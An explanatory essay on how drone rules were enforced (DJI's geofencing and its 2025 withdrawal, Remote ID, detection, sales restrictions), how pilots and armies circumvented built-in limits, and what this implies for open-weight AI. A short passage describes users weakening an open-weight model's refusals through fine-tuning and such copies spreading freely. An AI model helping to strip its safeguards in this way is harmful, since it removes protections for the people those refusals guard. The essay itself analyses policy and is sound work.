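# Enforcing rules on cheap, widespread drones, and what the record implies for open-weight AI

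## What did drone regulators want to control, and with what tools?

A mass-market drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that a person on the ground flies by radio. Most are battery-powered, with four propellers and a camera. Since about 2013, manufacturers and governments have tried to keep them away from airports, prisons, stadiums and wildfires, using tools that range from software inside the drone to bans on its sale.

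The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, at first treated drone users much like other pilots. In 2012 it required a traditional pilot certificate and prior approval for most flights, according to a 2019 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2016 the FAA's Part 107 rule allowed routine commercial drone flights. By then drones were consumer goods, and many of their users had no background in aviation.

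The pilot of a drone chooses where to go, and software does most of the flying. A flight controller, a small onboard computer, reads motion sensors many times a second and adjusts each motor to keep the aircraft level. A satellite-navigation (GPS) receiver supplies the position, so the drone can hover in place when the pilot lets go of the sticks and fly back to its take-off point if the radio link fails. A phone app shows the camera picture and a map, and on many models the pilot can draw a route for the drone to follow. Drones are also cheap. Those weighing between 250 grams and 25 kilograms that the United States imported from China in 2025 had an average declared value of $1,446.

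Regulators could use the same electronics, because a drone that computes its own position can check it against a map of forbidden zones or broadcast it to the police.

### How many drones, and who makes them

The latest FAA counts are for the end of 2025. Commercial owners register each aircraft, and the FAA's 2026 forecast put the active total at 424,516. Recreational flyers register themselves rather than their drones. The FAA counted 323,079 of these flyers and estimates from a survey that they fly about 1.59 million drones (a table in the same document gives 1.55 million, with bounds of 0.41 and 1.93 million). Import records suggest another 885,000 drones below 250 grams, which owners need not register if they fly only for fun. Together these figures give roughly 2.9 million drones, but only the commercial figure is a count rather than an estimate. The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025)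 lists 837,513 "drones registered", a widely quoted total that adds commercial aircraft to recreational flyers and so is not a count of either drones or people.

Most of these drones come from one company, DJI of Shenzhen. The trade site DroneXL (2026) reported that ASSURE, a university alliance that does research for the FAA, found that DJI made more than 96% of the drones its Remote ID sensors detected, against about 1% for the American maker Skydio. That figure is probably high, because the sensors miss drones that do not broadcast, including many home-built ones. DroneXL's count of 166 sensors at 64 locations also exactly matches a network that ASSURE describes on a project page as collecting data on DJI's drones. Estimates from sales put DJI's US share at 76% to 90%. Dedrone, which sells detection equipment, attributes 83% of its 2025 detections to DJI in *The Current & Future State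 of Airspace Defense*.

By any of these numbers, DJI is a control point, meaning a firm, service or physical good that many users depend on and that a government can use to enforce rules. One software update from DJI could change how most American drones operate near airports.

### The harms at issue

Aviation authorities worry most about a drone colliding with a crewed aircraft. Such collisions have been rare, and in 2019 the FAA knew of no deaths and very few injuries from small drones since Part 107 came out. Much of the damage has come from precautionary closures. London Gatwick received 115 reports of drones over three days in December 2018 and closed its only runway. Airlines cancelled more than 1,000 flights in 33 hours, at a cost of up to €64 million, according to *Drone Incident Management at Aerodromes* (2021), a manual from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA).

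Reports of drones are weak evidence, however. In April 2026 the crew of a United Airlines jet approaching San Diego reported hitting one at 3,000 feet, but neither the airline nor the FAA found physical evidence of a collision. Autonomy Global's *Certified Isn't the Same as Competent* cites that case along with 1,860 sighting reports made to the FAA in a year, and nobody knows how many of those were drones.

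Smuggling mostly means flying drugs and phones over prison walls. Spying covers two separate fears. An operator might point a camera at a neighbour or a military base, or a manufacturer or its government might collect data from other people's drones. No-fly zones do not prevent the second kind of spying.

Regulators also wanted to prevent attacks. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) cites an Associated Press count of more than 115 drone or missile strikes, claimed by Iran or militias it backs, that damaged 26 bases and other sites holding US equipment. The count includes missiles and comes from a war, so it is a poor guide to the risk of domestic attacks with shop-bought quadcopters.

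### The controls and who pays for them

Six of the controls below apply at successive stages, from the factory where a drone is made to the court where a violation is tried. Restrictions on sale affect a new model before any of these six do, but the United States turned to them last.

| Control | What it does | Who bears the duty | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in the product | A geofence compares the drone's position with a map and stops it from taking off in or entering a listed zone | Manufacturer, by law or by choice | Manufacturer; lawful users lose time when they need an exemption |
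| Registration | Ties a drone or its owner to a name and address | Owner | Owner, through a small fee |
| Identification in flight | Remote ID broadcasts the drone's identifier, its position and that of the operator or take-off point | Manufacturer builds it in; operator flies with it on | Buyer |
| Detection | Sensors find and track drones near a site | Airports, police and event organisers, often without a legal duty | Those sites and taxpayers |
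| Interception | Takes control of, jams or captures the drone | Only bodies that the law authorises | Taxpayers; bystanders share the risk |
| Punishment | Warnings, fines, seizure, prosecution | Operator answers; aviation authority and police investigate | Offender and taxpayers |
| Restriction on sale | Keeps new models off the market | Manufacturers and importers | Makers in lost sales, buyers in price and choice |

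A geofence is a safeguard that the maker builds into the drone. DJI installed geofencing in the United States although no federal rule required it to, and it withdrew its no-fly zones there in early 2025. Some of the most important zones last only a few hours, such as the temporary flight restrictions that the FAA declares over stadiums or wildfires. A map inside the drone helps with these only if someone has updated it.

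Drone registration began in December 2015 and uses a threshold rule, which applies only above a measurable limit. Drones lighter than 250 grams are exempt if their owners fly them purely for recreation. Manufacturers can design drones to stay under such a limit. DJI's Mini 4 Pro, which weighs just under 250 grams, was the model ASSURE's sensors detected most often, at 19% of detected drones.

The FAA issued the newer Remote ID rule in January 2021 and has fully enforced it since March 2024. GAO's *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024) lists three ways an operator can comply: fly a drone with the broadcast built in, attach a separate broadcast module, or stay inside a site that the FAA has set aside for drones without it. The FAA compares the signal to a licence plate. DJI's drones already sent a proprietary tracking signal, DroneID, which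 authorities could read with a DJI receiver, the AeroScope. A police force cannot use either signal if it has no receiver or does not know that it could have one.

Counter-drone systems detect and track drones and, where the law allows, stop them. Stopping a drone is the riskiest part, because jamming can interfere with other radio users and a disabled drone falls on whatever is below. In November 2026 the US Department of Transportation set up a process for federal agencies to judge jointly which of these systems they can use without endangering airliners.

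Under its policy, the FAA usually responds to violations with education first, then administrative action, and keeps civil penalties and the loss of a pilot's certificate for worse cases.

The American restriction on sales began in December 2025, when the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve radio equipment before anyone can sell it, stopped approving most new foreign-made drones. DJI told a court that the commission's actions would cost it about $1.56 billion, according to figures in AgFunderNews' *FCC action could wipe out $1.5bn in US drone sales in 2026*. As a party to the case, DJI has an incentive to estimate high.

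The tools in this sequence differ greatly in cost. A geofence or a Remote ID transmitter adds little to the price of each drone and travels with it. Detection and interception cost public money for each site and each day of protection.

### Careless, opportunistic and determined violators

When EASA (2021) announced the airport manual, it sorted the people behind drone incidents by motive: those unaware of the problems they cause, those who set out to disrupt (such as activists), and criminals or terrorists. Sorting them by how much effort they will make to get past a control is more useful for judging that control.

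Careless violators do not know the rule or do not check it. An example is someone who films near a hospital without realising that it has a helipad. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* reports that ASSURE's researchers found nearly 30% of their data points closer to a heliport than to an airport, and that they note charts and planning apps often leave heliports out. Opportunistic violators know the rule and break it when that is easy, like a hobbyist who flies above the general 400-foot limit for a wider picture because nobody is checking. Determined violators will spend money and effort, like a smuggling crew that builds its own drones without geofencing or Remote ID and accepts the loss of any the police seize.

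The flight alone seldom shows which kind of person was flying the drone. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) reports charges against a 26-year-old Texan who allegedly flew a DJI drone in restricted airspace in Houston on the opening day of the 2026 World Cup, trying to film a church. He was careless if he didn't know about the restriction, or opportunistic if he knew and thought nobody would mind, but the drone's track would look the same in both cases.

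A geofence suits careless pilots almost perfectly because it works even if they know nothing. It also deters opportunists, who find it a nuisance to get around, but it does nothing against a home-built aircraft. Remote ID works less directly. It may deter opportunists who expect someone to trace the signal, and it helps police find careless pilots after the fact, but it cannot locate an operator who has switched it off. Interception doesn't need the drone owner's cooperation, which is the main argument for paying so much for it. Each control is open to its own kind of circumvention, which here means any way of escaping a control, such as modified software, exempt or home-built products, false identification or disguised imports.

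To illustrate why the mix matters with invented numbers, suppose a city has 1,000 incursions a year, of which 980 are careless, 18 opportunistic and 2 determined. A geofence that stops all the careless flights and half the opportunistic ones cuts the total by almost 99%, to 11, but those 11 include both determined flights. The city has solved most of its problem if it fears collisions but none of it if it fears an attack, though police can now give more attention to each remaining flight.

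Open-weight AI models raise the same question. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, the numbers that encode what it learned, and then run, copy and modify the model without its developer. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, a built-in safeguard much like a geofence, but users can weaken the refusals through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. The developer cannot turn off a copy on someone else's computer. As with drones, a few makers put limits into a product they no longer control once others have it, and the value of those limits depends on who is trying to remove them and how hard they try.

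### Four measures of success

Arguments about whether drone rules "work" often go wrong because the two sides are counting different things.

The equipment fitted to drones is the easiest thing to count. In April 2025, about half of commercial drone registrations listed Remote ID, according to ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis (A11L.UAS.91)* (2025). That figure doesn't measure how people fly their drones, since a drone with a working transmitter can still fly over a runway.

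Measuring whether operators obey the rules requires data on flights, which are hard to interpret. ASSURE's later work found that 58% of operations were above the height limits on the FAA's maps of airspace near airports. This doesn't establish that those flights broke the rules, though DroneXL called it a compliance problem. The maps show how high the FAA may authorise a flight without further safety analysis. Operators can hold separate permission to fly higher, and the sensors cannot detect who has it. The sensors also miss every drone without Remote ID, and the people flying those drones probably include the operators least inclined to obey.

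Police and ministers like to announce how many violators they have caught. Authorities seized more than 500 drones in roughly the first three weeks of the World Cup, according to Scripps News' *Drone crackdown* (2026). That number rises when more people break the rule or when police look harder, and nobody can tell which happened without an estimate of the flights that went unnoticed.

The rules are meant to prevent harm, but there is less evidence for this than for their other effects. Measuring it requires guessing what would have happened without the rules, and events like fatal collisions are so rare that there is hardly a baseline for comparison. In 2019, GAO found that the FAA had no plans to identify the data it would need to tell whether its oversight was working. The FAA accepted GAO's recommendation to do so.

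Gatwick shows that preventing harm can be a very different task from catching violators. The losses came from keeping the runway shut while nobody could be sure whether a drone was still nearby. Equipment that could have ruled one out within minutes might have saved most of the €64 million without leading to an arrest.

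## What did manufacturer geofencing achieve, and why did DJI drop it?

A geofence depends on an accurate position fix and a current map. DJI's system got its position from GPS, as Leswing (2015) explained in *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*, and the motors would not start inside a no-fly zone. A drone that reached the edge from outside braked and hovered. According to DJI's description in Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* (2025), a drone that got inside landed automatically, and the pilot could steer it only sideways as it descended.

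DJI graded its zones by how much they restricted flight. *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019) describes four grades. A Warning Zone only displayed a message in the app. In an Enhanced Warning Zone, the software blocked flight until the pilot dismissed the message. Anyone with a verified DJI account could unlock an Authorization Zone, but a Restricted Zone stayed closed unless DJI granted an unlock. Each airport had a circle at its centre where drones could not fly. Beyond that circle, out to about a mile, the height limit started at 66 feet and rose gradually with distance to 1,640 feet.

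*A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) points out that badly drawn zones, faulty satellite receivers, rough weather and mechanical failures can all let a drone into closed airspace. Outdated maps are a more ordinary problem, especially for temporary flight restrictions. In September 2017 a DJI Phantom 4 hit a US Army Black Hawk helicopter about 300 feet above the water off Staten Island, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The area was under a temporary restriction, but the drone's pilot relied on DJI's app and got no warning. His tablet had only Wi-Fi and so no current data, according to AOPA's *Drone far beyond sight during Black Hawk collision*. A tablet with mobile data might not have helped, because DJI had switched off its temporary-restriction function at the time, as sUAS News noted in 2017.

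### From the first no-fly zones to a checkbox

DJI introduced its first no-fly zones in 2013. In January 2015 one of its Phantom drones crashed on the White House grounds, and within three weeks the company was preparing an update to keep motors from starting in a 15-mile zone around Washington. The security technologist Bruce Schneier predicted in *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones* (2015) that this would fail in all the ways that copy protection on films and music fails. Several readers replied that he had missed the point, because the update was meant to stop people who didn't know the rules, and it could do that even if a hacker could bypass it.

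DJI announced a much larger system, Geospatial Environment Online (GEO), in November 2015. It added prisons and power plants to the map and supplied live data on temporary flight restrictions. Users could unlock some zones themselves by giving a phone number and a credit card, so that DJI could identify them. DJI promised that its drones would "by default" not take off in or fly into sensitive places. A public trial followed in January 2016 (Schroth, 2016, *DJI releases public beta of GEO*), and the full launch came that July. In 2018 DJI refined the shape of its airport zones.

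DJI first replaced its no-fly zones with warnings in January 2024, in Britain and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* reported that the other EU countries would get the change in January 2025. The change took effect in the United States on 13 January 2025. DJI (2025) announced that its Restricted Zones would become Enhanced Warning Zones based on FAA data. A pilot can dismiss the new warning by ticking a checkbox and accepting responsibility for the flight, according to DroneXL (2025).

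Those announcements cover only the United States, Britain and the EU, and do not show where else DJI's software still blocked flights in late 2026. Some governments require geofencing by law, so DJI cannot choose to drop it there.

### DJI's reasons and the critics' reply

DJI gave its main reasons in the announcement and expanded on them a few days later. When it introduced geofencing, small drones were new and few rules covered them. By 2025 aviation authorities had published official maps, and police could trace a drone through Remote ID. Regulators also hold the operator responsible for a flight, and DJI argued that the operator should therefore decide whether to fly. It also said it had seen "no evidence of increased risk" after the change in Europe.

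The argument from responsibility is weaker than it sounds, because American pilots were already responsible for their flights while the geofence was on. The NTSB stressed this after the Black Hawk collision, warning that a pilot could not rely solely on an uncertified app (AIN, 2017). GEO also kept motors from starting, which is hard to reconcile with DJI's claim that it had always been educational and never an enforcement tool. Remote ID may help police find a pilot, but it doesn't stop the drone from taking off.

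Brendan Schulman, who led GEO's development as DJI's head of policy before leaving the company, called the withdrawal "a remarkable shift in drone safety strategy". He expected it to most affect the pilots who knew least about airspace restrictions. The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports* also quotes him as saying there had been "substantial evidence" over the years that geofencing made flying safer.

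Some critics suspected a political motive. Moore pointed out in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the announcement came ten days after the US Department of Commerce published a notice that could lead to a ban on DJI's drones. DJI denied any link and said it had planned to make the change months earlier but delayed it to make sure the update worked properly. The European rollout, which began a year before the notice, supports DJI's account of the policy, though politics may still have affected the date.

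Hunterbrook, a news outlet that covered the American change on the day it was announced, has an affiliated investment fund that may trade on its reporting, though it disclosed that the fund held no positions related to this story at publication. The connection matters little for the basic facts, which match DJI's own announcement. It is more of a reason for caution about Hunterbrook's suggestion that hundreds of sensitive sites might now have to deploy counter-drone systems, because the article names two publicly traded companies that sell them.

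### The burden on lawful users

DJI's strongest argument for dropping geofencing was that it blocked pilots who were authorized to fly. The FAA runs an automated service, LAANC, that approves many flights near airports instantly. A pilot with that approval could still find the drone locked, and then had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the request. DJI had based its airport zones on an international standard for airports, which did not always match the FAA's maps.

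DJI said the delays were worst for public safety agencies, which often fly at short notice. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, a guide for Colorado agencies, includes a template letter asking DJI to unlock every drone an agency owns. The letter goes on agency letterhead and states that the agency's pilots hold FAA certificates. A fire department that sent it in advance could probably avoid a wait during an emergency. DJI gave no figures for how long its reviews took or how many flights they prevented, so the size of this burden is hard to judge.

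DJI also could have fixed most of these problems without removing the block. In 2018, researchers at Embry-Riddle, an American aviation university, recommended that manufacturers connect geofences to LAANC and issue an unlock code with each approved flight, according to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*. In 2025 DJI adopted the shapes on the FAA's maps but dropped the block, and DroneXL noted that it also left out the height limits that LAANC shows. DJI's map now shows pilots that the airspace is controlled, but not how high the FAA would allow a drone to fly there.

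### A safeguard that no American rule required

DJI did not need permission to make the change. FAA spokesperson Ian Gregor confirmed to The Verge that the agency "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers". DJI defended the change by pointing out that regulators had had more than a decade to make geofencing compulsory and had chosen other tools.

In 2015 Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in the United States. The bill stalled, but Leswing suggested that this might not matter because the industry seemed ready to solve the problem itself. DJI's rival 3D Robotics announced a geofence in the same week as GEO. Kevin Pomfret, a lawyer who worked on drones, thought such moves might persuade regulators to "hold off on draconian legislation". If he was right, voluntary geofencing helped to prevent a law that would have stopped DJI from removing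 its geofence ten years later.

The one advantage of voluntary action was speed. DJI could close Washington's airspace to its drones within weeks of the White House crash, far faster than Congress or the FAA could have written a rule. But the same control also let DJI switch off its temporary-restriction function in 2017, and no rule required it to keep the function running or arrange a substitute.

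Some pilots had come to depend on geofencing, including one found by the Black Hawk investigation. Lawyers for the man whose drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles in January 2025 cited his reliance on DJI's geofence and its failure, according to Courthouse News. Moore notes, however, that the aircraft seems to have been outside the restricted area at the time.

### Flights in the zones while the geofence was on

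A former member of a counter-drone team described in Commercial UAV News how geofencing kept drones on the ground. "Dozens and dozens of times", the team detected a DJI drone in airspace it was protecting while the pilot switched the equipment off and on, trying to work out why the motors wouldn't start. The delay gave police time to find the pilot and explain the rules before the drone took off. The same writer says the zones were never a true barrier, since a pilot could obtain an unlock code or use modified firmware. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the careless pilot well, since someone who knew about the zone would have guessed the problem more easily.

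Wallace and colleagues collected the best measurements. For 19 days in early 2018, they ran one of DJI's AeroScope receivers on a roof in Tampa, Florida, and compared 258 detections with DJI's zones. *On the Lookout* (Werfelman, 2018) describes a similar study that they and other researchers ran in Daytona Beach for 13 days that May, with 190 usable detections. DJI's zones overlap, so the Tampa figures for each zone add up to more than the total.

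| Zone | What the pilot had to do to fly | Tampa (258 detections) | Daytona Beach (190 detections) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing | 227 (88%) | More than 85%, in the lower-level warning zones |
| Enhanced Warning | Dismiss a message | 129 (50%) | Included in the figure above |
| Authorization | Use a verified DJI account | 2 (under 1%) | About 14 (7.4%) |
| Restricted | Get an unlock from DJI | 0 | About 12 (6.3%) |

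Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing is effective only if it restricts the flight in some way. The Tampa figures are consistent with this. But an AeroScope detects flights, not blocked attempts, and the study doesn't estimate how many people would have flown in Tampa's Restricted Zones if the software had let them. There may have been few. Flying in a warning zone is also often legal. The 258 detections came from only 77 drones, so a few pilots could account for many of the dismissed warnings.

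The Daytona Beach results are harder to interpret because some or all of the dozen flights in Restricted Zones may have had DJI's permission. We can't count them as geofencing failures, but they do show that drones flew in "no-fly zones".

The Enhanced Warning row matters most for judging the 2025 change, because DJI moved its former no-fly zones into that category, where half of Tampa's detections had occurred.

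Even when fully in force, the geofence did not keep drones away from aircraft. Embry-Riddle researchers recorded at least 24 occasions between August 2018 and July 2021 when a drone came within 500 feet of a piloted aircraft around Dallas-Fort Worth Airport, according to AIN's *Embry-Riddle Study Examines Drone, Aircraft Close Calls* (2023). That is about one every six weeks at a single airport, and the sensor could detect only DJI's drones. Some of the drones may not have entered a Restricted Zone, because aircraft descend over many miles beyond the zone around an airport.

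ASSURE found similar gaps in 2024. During a temporary flight restriction for a VIP visit to Indianapolis that July, its sensors detected two DJI drones inside the zone. The researchers suspected that the police were flying one, but could not explain the other, which had a poor view of the protected site. In Terre Haute, Indiana, they tracked a drone as it flew from a fast-food restaurant over a federal prison and then over the county jail. They had no records of who had permission to fly, so neither case is a proven violation.

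### Before and after the withdrawal

No clean before-and-after study of the withdrawal exists. ASSURE's FAA-funded study of drone traffic, A50, came closest in time, but its researchers had finished collecting data when DJI made the change. In their March 2025 report, they call the effect unknown but predict more incursions into temporary flight restrictions, airports and critical infrastructure, because DJI's drones are very common and some people were already flying them over prisons and military sites. The forecast is sensible, but those flights took place with the geofence on, so they are evidence of its failures as well as of the demand it was holding back.

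Drone sightings near airports show no obvious jump after DJI dropped its geofence. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) reports 617 sightings in April to June 2025, the first full quarter after the change, then 532, 304, 320 and 601 in the next four quarters. The near-doubling in the title is mostly due to the return of warm weather, since the two spring quarters almost match. Magill gives one figure from before the change, 382 for the last quarter of 2019, and the same quarter of 2025 was a fifth lower. The first four full quarters without the geofence had 1,773 reports in total, close to the 1,762 that Wallace and colleagues give for 2016, when there were far fewer drones.

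Those numbers are only weak evidence that the geofence made little difference, because nobody knows how many of the reported objects were drones. ASSURE compared sighting reports with its sensor data at three smaller airports and found that where drones flew most did not predict where people reported seeing them, although it had only 28 reports to compare.

Reports of drone sightings were also unusually high just before the change. Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* recounts that in December 2024 federal agencies said they had received more than 5,000 alleged sightings in a matter of weeks. A comparison that starts from that winter would have an inflated baseline and could make the withdrawal look harmless. The geofence also disappeared gradually, because pilots had to connect the app to the internet and accept the update, so on any given day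 in 2025 only some DJI drones still had the old zones.

Dividing incidents by the number of drones would help, but nobody knows that number. According to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), the FAA forecast in 2025 that the commercial fleet would pass one million by the end of that year. In its 2026 forecast, the FAA reported fewer than half that many active commercial drones for the same date.

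Sensor counts don't rely on witnesses, who can be mistaken, but they rise as more sensors are installed. Dedrone counted more than 12,600 drones violating no-fly zones around events in 2024, up 8% from 2023, according to an article in Commercial UAV News. The article said early figures for 2025 pointed to a further rise. The count was already rising in 2024, when the American geofence was still on, so a further rise in 2025 could simply continue that trend.

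Germany has a longer record without the geofence because DJI ended its no-fly zones there a year earlier. *Drones still a problem even with little traffic*, from the German air traffic control company DFS, reports 158 drone incidents in 2018 and 125 in 2019, when the geofence was in force. In 2024, the first year of warnings only, there were 161. That is about the same as in 2018, which gives some support to DJI's claim that Europe saw no added risk. The count rose by 40% to 225 in 2025, but DFS's *Air traffic in Germany 2025* (2026) notes that Federal Police units received drone detection systems that year, which could explain the increase. In the first four months of 2026 there were 108 disruptions, compared with 47 in the same months of 2025, according to osna.fm's *Drone Attacks Double at German Airports, Prompting Call for Stronger Airspace Security*.

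If removing the block had led many careless pilots to fly near German airports, the first sign should have appeared in 2024. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed in numbers like these. To look for one, researchers could return to a site like Tampa with a comparable receiver and count DJI flights inside the old Restricted Zones, where they found none in 2018.

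## Who got round the built-in limits?

By June 2017, less than a year after the full launch of DJI's GEO system, pilots could buy a way to remove it. A small Russian business sold modifications for several DJI models, some as software and some as electronic parts. IBTimes UK found prices from $200 to $550. The $200 modification lifted the altitude limit on one model, and the $550 one was a part that removed another model's no-fly zones, height limit and speed limit. SiliconANGLE (2017) put the average at around $200.

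According to Vice's *Drone Pilots Are Buying Russian Software*, the modifications let buyers fly in zones that DJI kept closed even to pilots who had officially opted out of GEO, such as the air directly over a runway. The drone's GPS functions still worked, so it could fly home by itself. Some pilots doubted that the products were real and tried to raise money for a test purchase. Kevin Finisterre, a drone security researcher who had ordered from the site, vouched for it but said there were several simpler ways past the zones. "Everyone wants an easy tool they can just click on, or pay for," he said. If he was right, customers were paying for convenience, because the knowledge was already circulating.

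### The price falls to nothing

The seller's advantage didn't last. *Russian Drone Mod Jailbreaks DJI Safety Feature* (Reagan, 2017) described drone owners cheering the paid products on 27 June. Twelve days later SiliconANGLE, citing the technology site Neowin, reported that hackers had taken the software apart and released it for free. Once one skilled person had done the hard part, everyone else could copy the result. Open-weight AI models with weakened safeguards spread in the same way.

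A $550 modification from an unknown seller suits determined violators and professionals who lose money whenever their drone won't start. A free one is accessible to opportunists with an evening to spare, but careless pilots have no reason to look for either.

Some of the demand came from lawful users. The seller's spokesman told Vice that the idea came from his own aerial filming company, whose flights DJI's zones had blocked even when local authorities had approved them. He had a commercial reason to say this, but his account fits the complaints that later helped DJI decide to drop geofencing. It also suggests that when limits block too much, authorized pilots help to pay for tools that anyone can then use.

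DJI responded with software updates and warnings. It refused warranty repairs on drones damaged by tampering, and its head of European policy called the limits "advisory" and meant for "the average responsible person". DJI issued an update against unauthorized changes in 2017, but Finisterre, who had been warning the company since at least April, told the security firm Sophos that the flaws he had disclosed were still there after the update. DJI was still looking for security flaws in September, according to Fortune's *World's Biggest Drone Maker Tries to Fix Security Flaw* (2017). A pilot who has removed the limits also has good reason not to install an update.

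### How many pilots used modified drones?

Sales figures for the 2017 products are not public, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In early 2018, half a year after free modifications became available, the receiver in Tampa logged no DJI flights in Restricted Zones. Modified drones were probably rare there, unless their pilots had also disabled the tracking signal that the receiver relied on.

By contrast, a security contractor told Politico that any DJI drone seen in Washington "has been hacked or manipulated to enable flight in these zones", according to a summary by The Droning Company. Officials thought most of the pilots were joyriders, hobbyist hackers or people who wanted an unusual picture, and did not suspect foreign governments.

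The contractor's remark is consistent with geofencing working as well as with it failing. If the software keeps every unmodified drone on the ground, the only DJI drones left to see are modified ones. It is more worrying that the pilots were joyriders and photographers. They are opportunists, and by then modifying a drone had become easy enough for some of them to bother.

### What skilled researchers could do

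Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues tested DJI's protections in *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, presented in 2023 at NDSS, an academic conference on computer security. They found 16 flaws in four of the five DJI devices they examined. Some only crashed the software, while others gave an attacker enough access to disable protections such as the geofence. An attacker could exploit 14 of the flaws remotely through the operator's phone, and some of those could bring down a drone in mid-flight.

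DroneID, the tracking signal, did badly too. DJI had said that it was encrypted, and the researchers showed that anyone with cheap radio equipment could read it. They could also switch off or falsify the position data, and on one model they could change the serial number that identified the drone. They concluded that the positions reported to authorities were "questionable and non-actionable". (Forged broadcasts are a problem for the legal Remote ID system as well.)

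DJI fixed all the flaws after the researchers reported them privately, and corrected its statement about encryption. Because DJI dominates the market, a single flaw or repair could affect the security of most consumer drones. The study shows what a team of nine specialists could do, but it doesn't measure how many drone owners did anything similar. It still gives reason to doubt that a built-in limit would stop someone with the money to hire such a team.

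### Modified drones in the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gave many people a strong reason to modify drones. Both armies flew DJI's camera drones, and an AeroScope receiver could reveal the pilot's location. A Ukrainian air-intelligence unit told C4ISRNET, an American military technology publication, that Russian forces could find its operators and start targeting them within five or six minutes.

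In March 2022 a Ukrainian minister asked DJI to block the products that were helping Russia. DJI replied that the tracking function "cannot be turned off". Researchers had known since 2018 that this was wrong, and in early May programmers released free software that hid drones from AeroScope, DJI's drone-detection system. A Ukrainian officer said that drones resistant to the software began to appear around June. DJI responded quickly for a hardware company, but the change mostly affected new drones, and some units already used other programs that did the same job.

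It would be odd to call these pilots violators. The tracking signal was meant to help police find people flying near airports, but in a war it helped artillery target the pilots. A manufacturer that builds in a control can't be sure who will end up using it, and pilots it endangers will work much harder to remove it than a hobbyist would.

Russian volunteers have made the largest claim about modified drones. They developed a replacement for DJI's software, called "1001", that removes flight limits and makes the drones more useful to soldiers. In August 2024 they claimed to have modified more than 90,000 drones, an average of 7,500 a month, at over 400 service points. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, doubted the numbers, and DroneXL noted that nobody could check them independently. By March 2025 the claim had grown to around 200,000, according to The Record's *Cyberattack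 deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*.

Going from 90,000 to 200,000 drones in seven or eight months would take about 14,000 to 16,000 a month, roughly double the earlier rate. That is possible for a growing network. But the developers gain prestige and probably donations from a high total, and the total might include some drones twice if those drones came back for a newer version. Even a quarter of the claimed figure would be 50,000 drones, far more than anyone has documented among civilian pilots.

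Service centres installed "1001" from laptops that received it from a remote server, and the developers did not publish it for download. In 2025 unknown attackers broke into the distribution system, displayed false messages on the laptops and shut the system down. The developers said the software itself was unharmed but told operators to disconnect their laptops as a precaution. Oleg Shakirov, a Russian cybersecurity expert, said the centres could not modify any more drones without working laptops. It is unclear how long the disruption lasted. The developers reported the attack themselves, and because it embarrassed them, their account of it is easier to believe than their totals.

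Circumvention can have control points too. The developers kept the software away from the enemy and from DJI by keeping it private, but this made every service centre depend on the same supply. The attack probably did nothing to drones that already carried "1001", and a similar attack would have done little against the modification that hackers gave away in 2017, because copies were already on other people's computers.

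### Drones that never had the limits

A pilot can avoid geofencing without defeating any security. Geofencing was voluntary in the United States, so a buyer could choose a drone without it. A hobbyist can also assemble a drone from a frame, motors and a general-purpose flight controller, and it will have no map of forbidden zones unless the builder adds one. An update from DJI affects neither route.

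Building a drone takes more skill than buying one, which deters most careless and opportunistic pilots, but the effort is modest for a criminal business. SEROCU, a police unit that investigates organised crime in south-east England, described two people who used a "purpose-built drone" to smuggle drugs, weapons and phones into 17 prisons, 105 times in all, between January and June of one year. The most expensive of the 2017 modifications cost $550, which would have been about $5 a delivery if they had bought it instead.

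Smugglers with heavy loads tend to use larger drones. Joel Anderson, who runs South Carolina's prisons, told Fox News that the first smuggling drones carried about four pounds at up to 45 miles an hour, and that newer ones carry 25-pound bags at more than 75. Corrections1's *'It is not a question of if, but when'* reported that staff at Fort Dix, a federal prison in New Jersey, intercepted a 46-pound delivery. The drones that Schiller and colleagues tested weigh a kilogram or less and could not lift such loads, so the geofences in small camera drones are irrelevant to smugglers who need much bigger machines.

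### Stopping most violations but little of the harm

Whether these gaps matter depends on how much harm each kind of violator does. Suppose careless violators commit 95 of every 100 violations and do 1 unit of harm each time, while determined violators commit the other 5 and do 50 units each time. The total harm is 95 × 1 + 5 × 50 = 345.

A built-in limit that stops 90% of the careless violations and 10% of the determined ones would prevent, on average, 85.5 careless violations and 0.5 determined ones, so violations would fall by 86%. The harm prevented would be 85.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 50 = 110.5 units, or only 32% of the total. Determined violators would cause nearly all the remaining harm, 225 units out of 234.5.

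The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 50. With everything else fixed, a different figure for the harm of a determined violation changes the picture like this:

| Harm of one determined violation | Violations prevented | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as a careless one) | 86% | 86% |
| 10 | 86% | 62% |
| 50 | 86% | 32% |
| 500 | 86% | 13% |

The limit always prevents at least 10% of the harm, because it stops 10% of determined violators. Accidental collisions near airports belong in the upper rows of the table, and attacks belong near the bottom.

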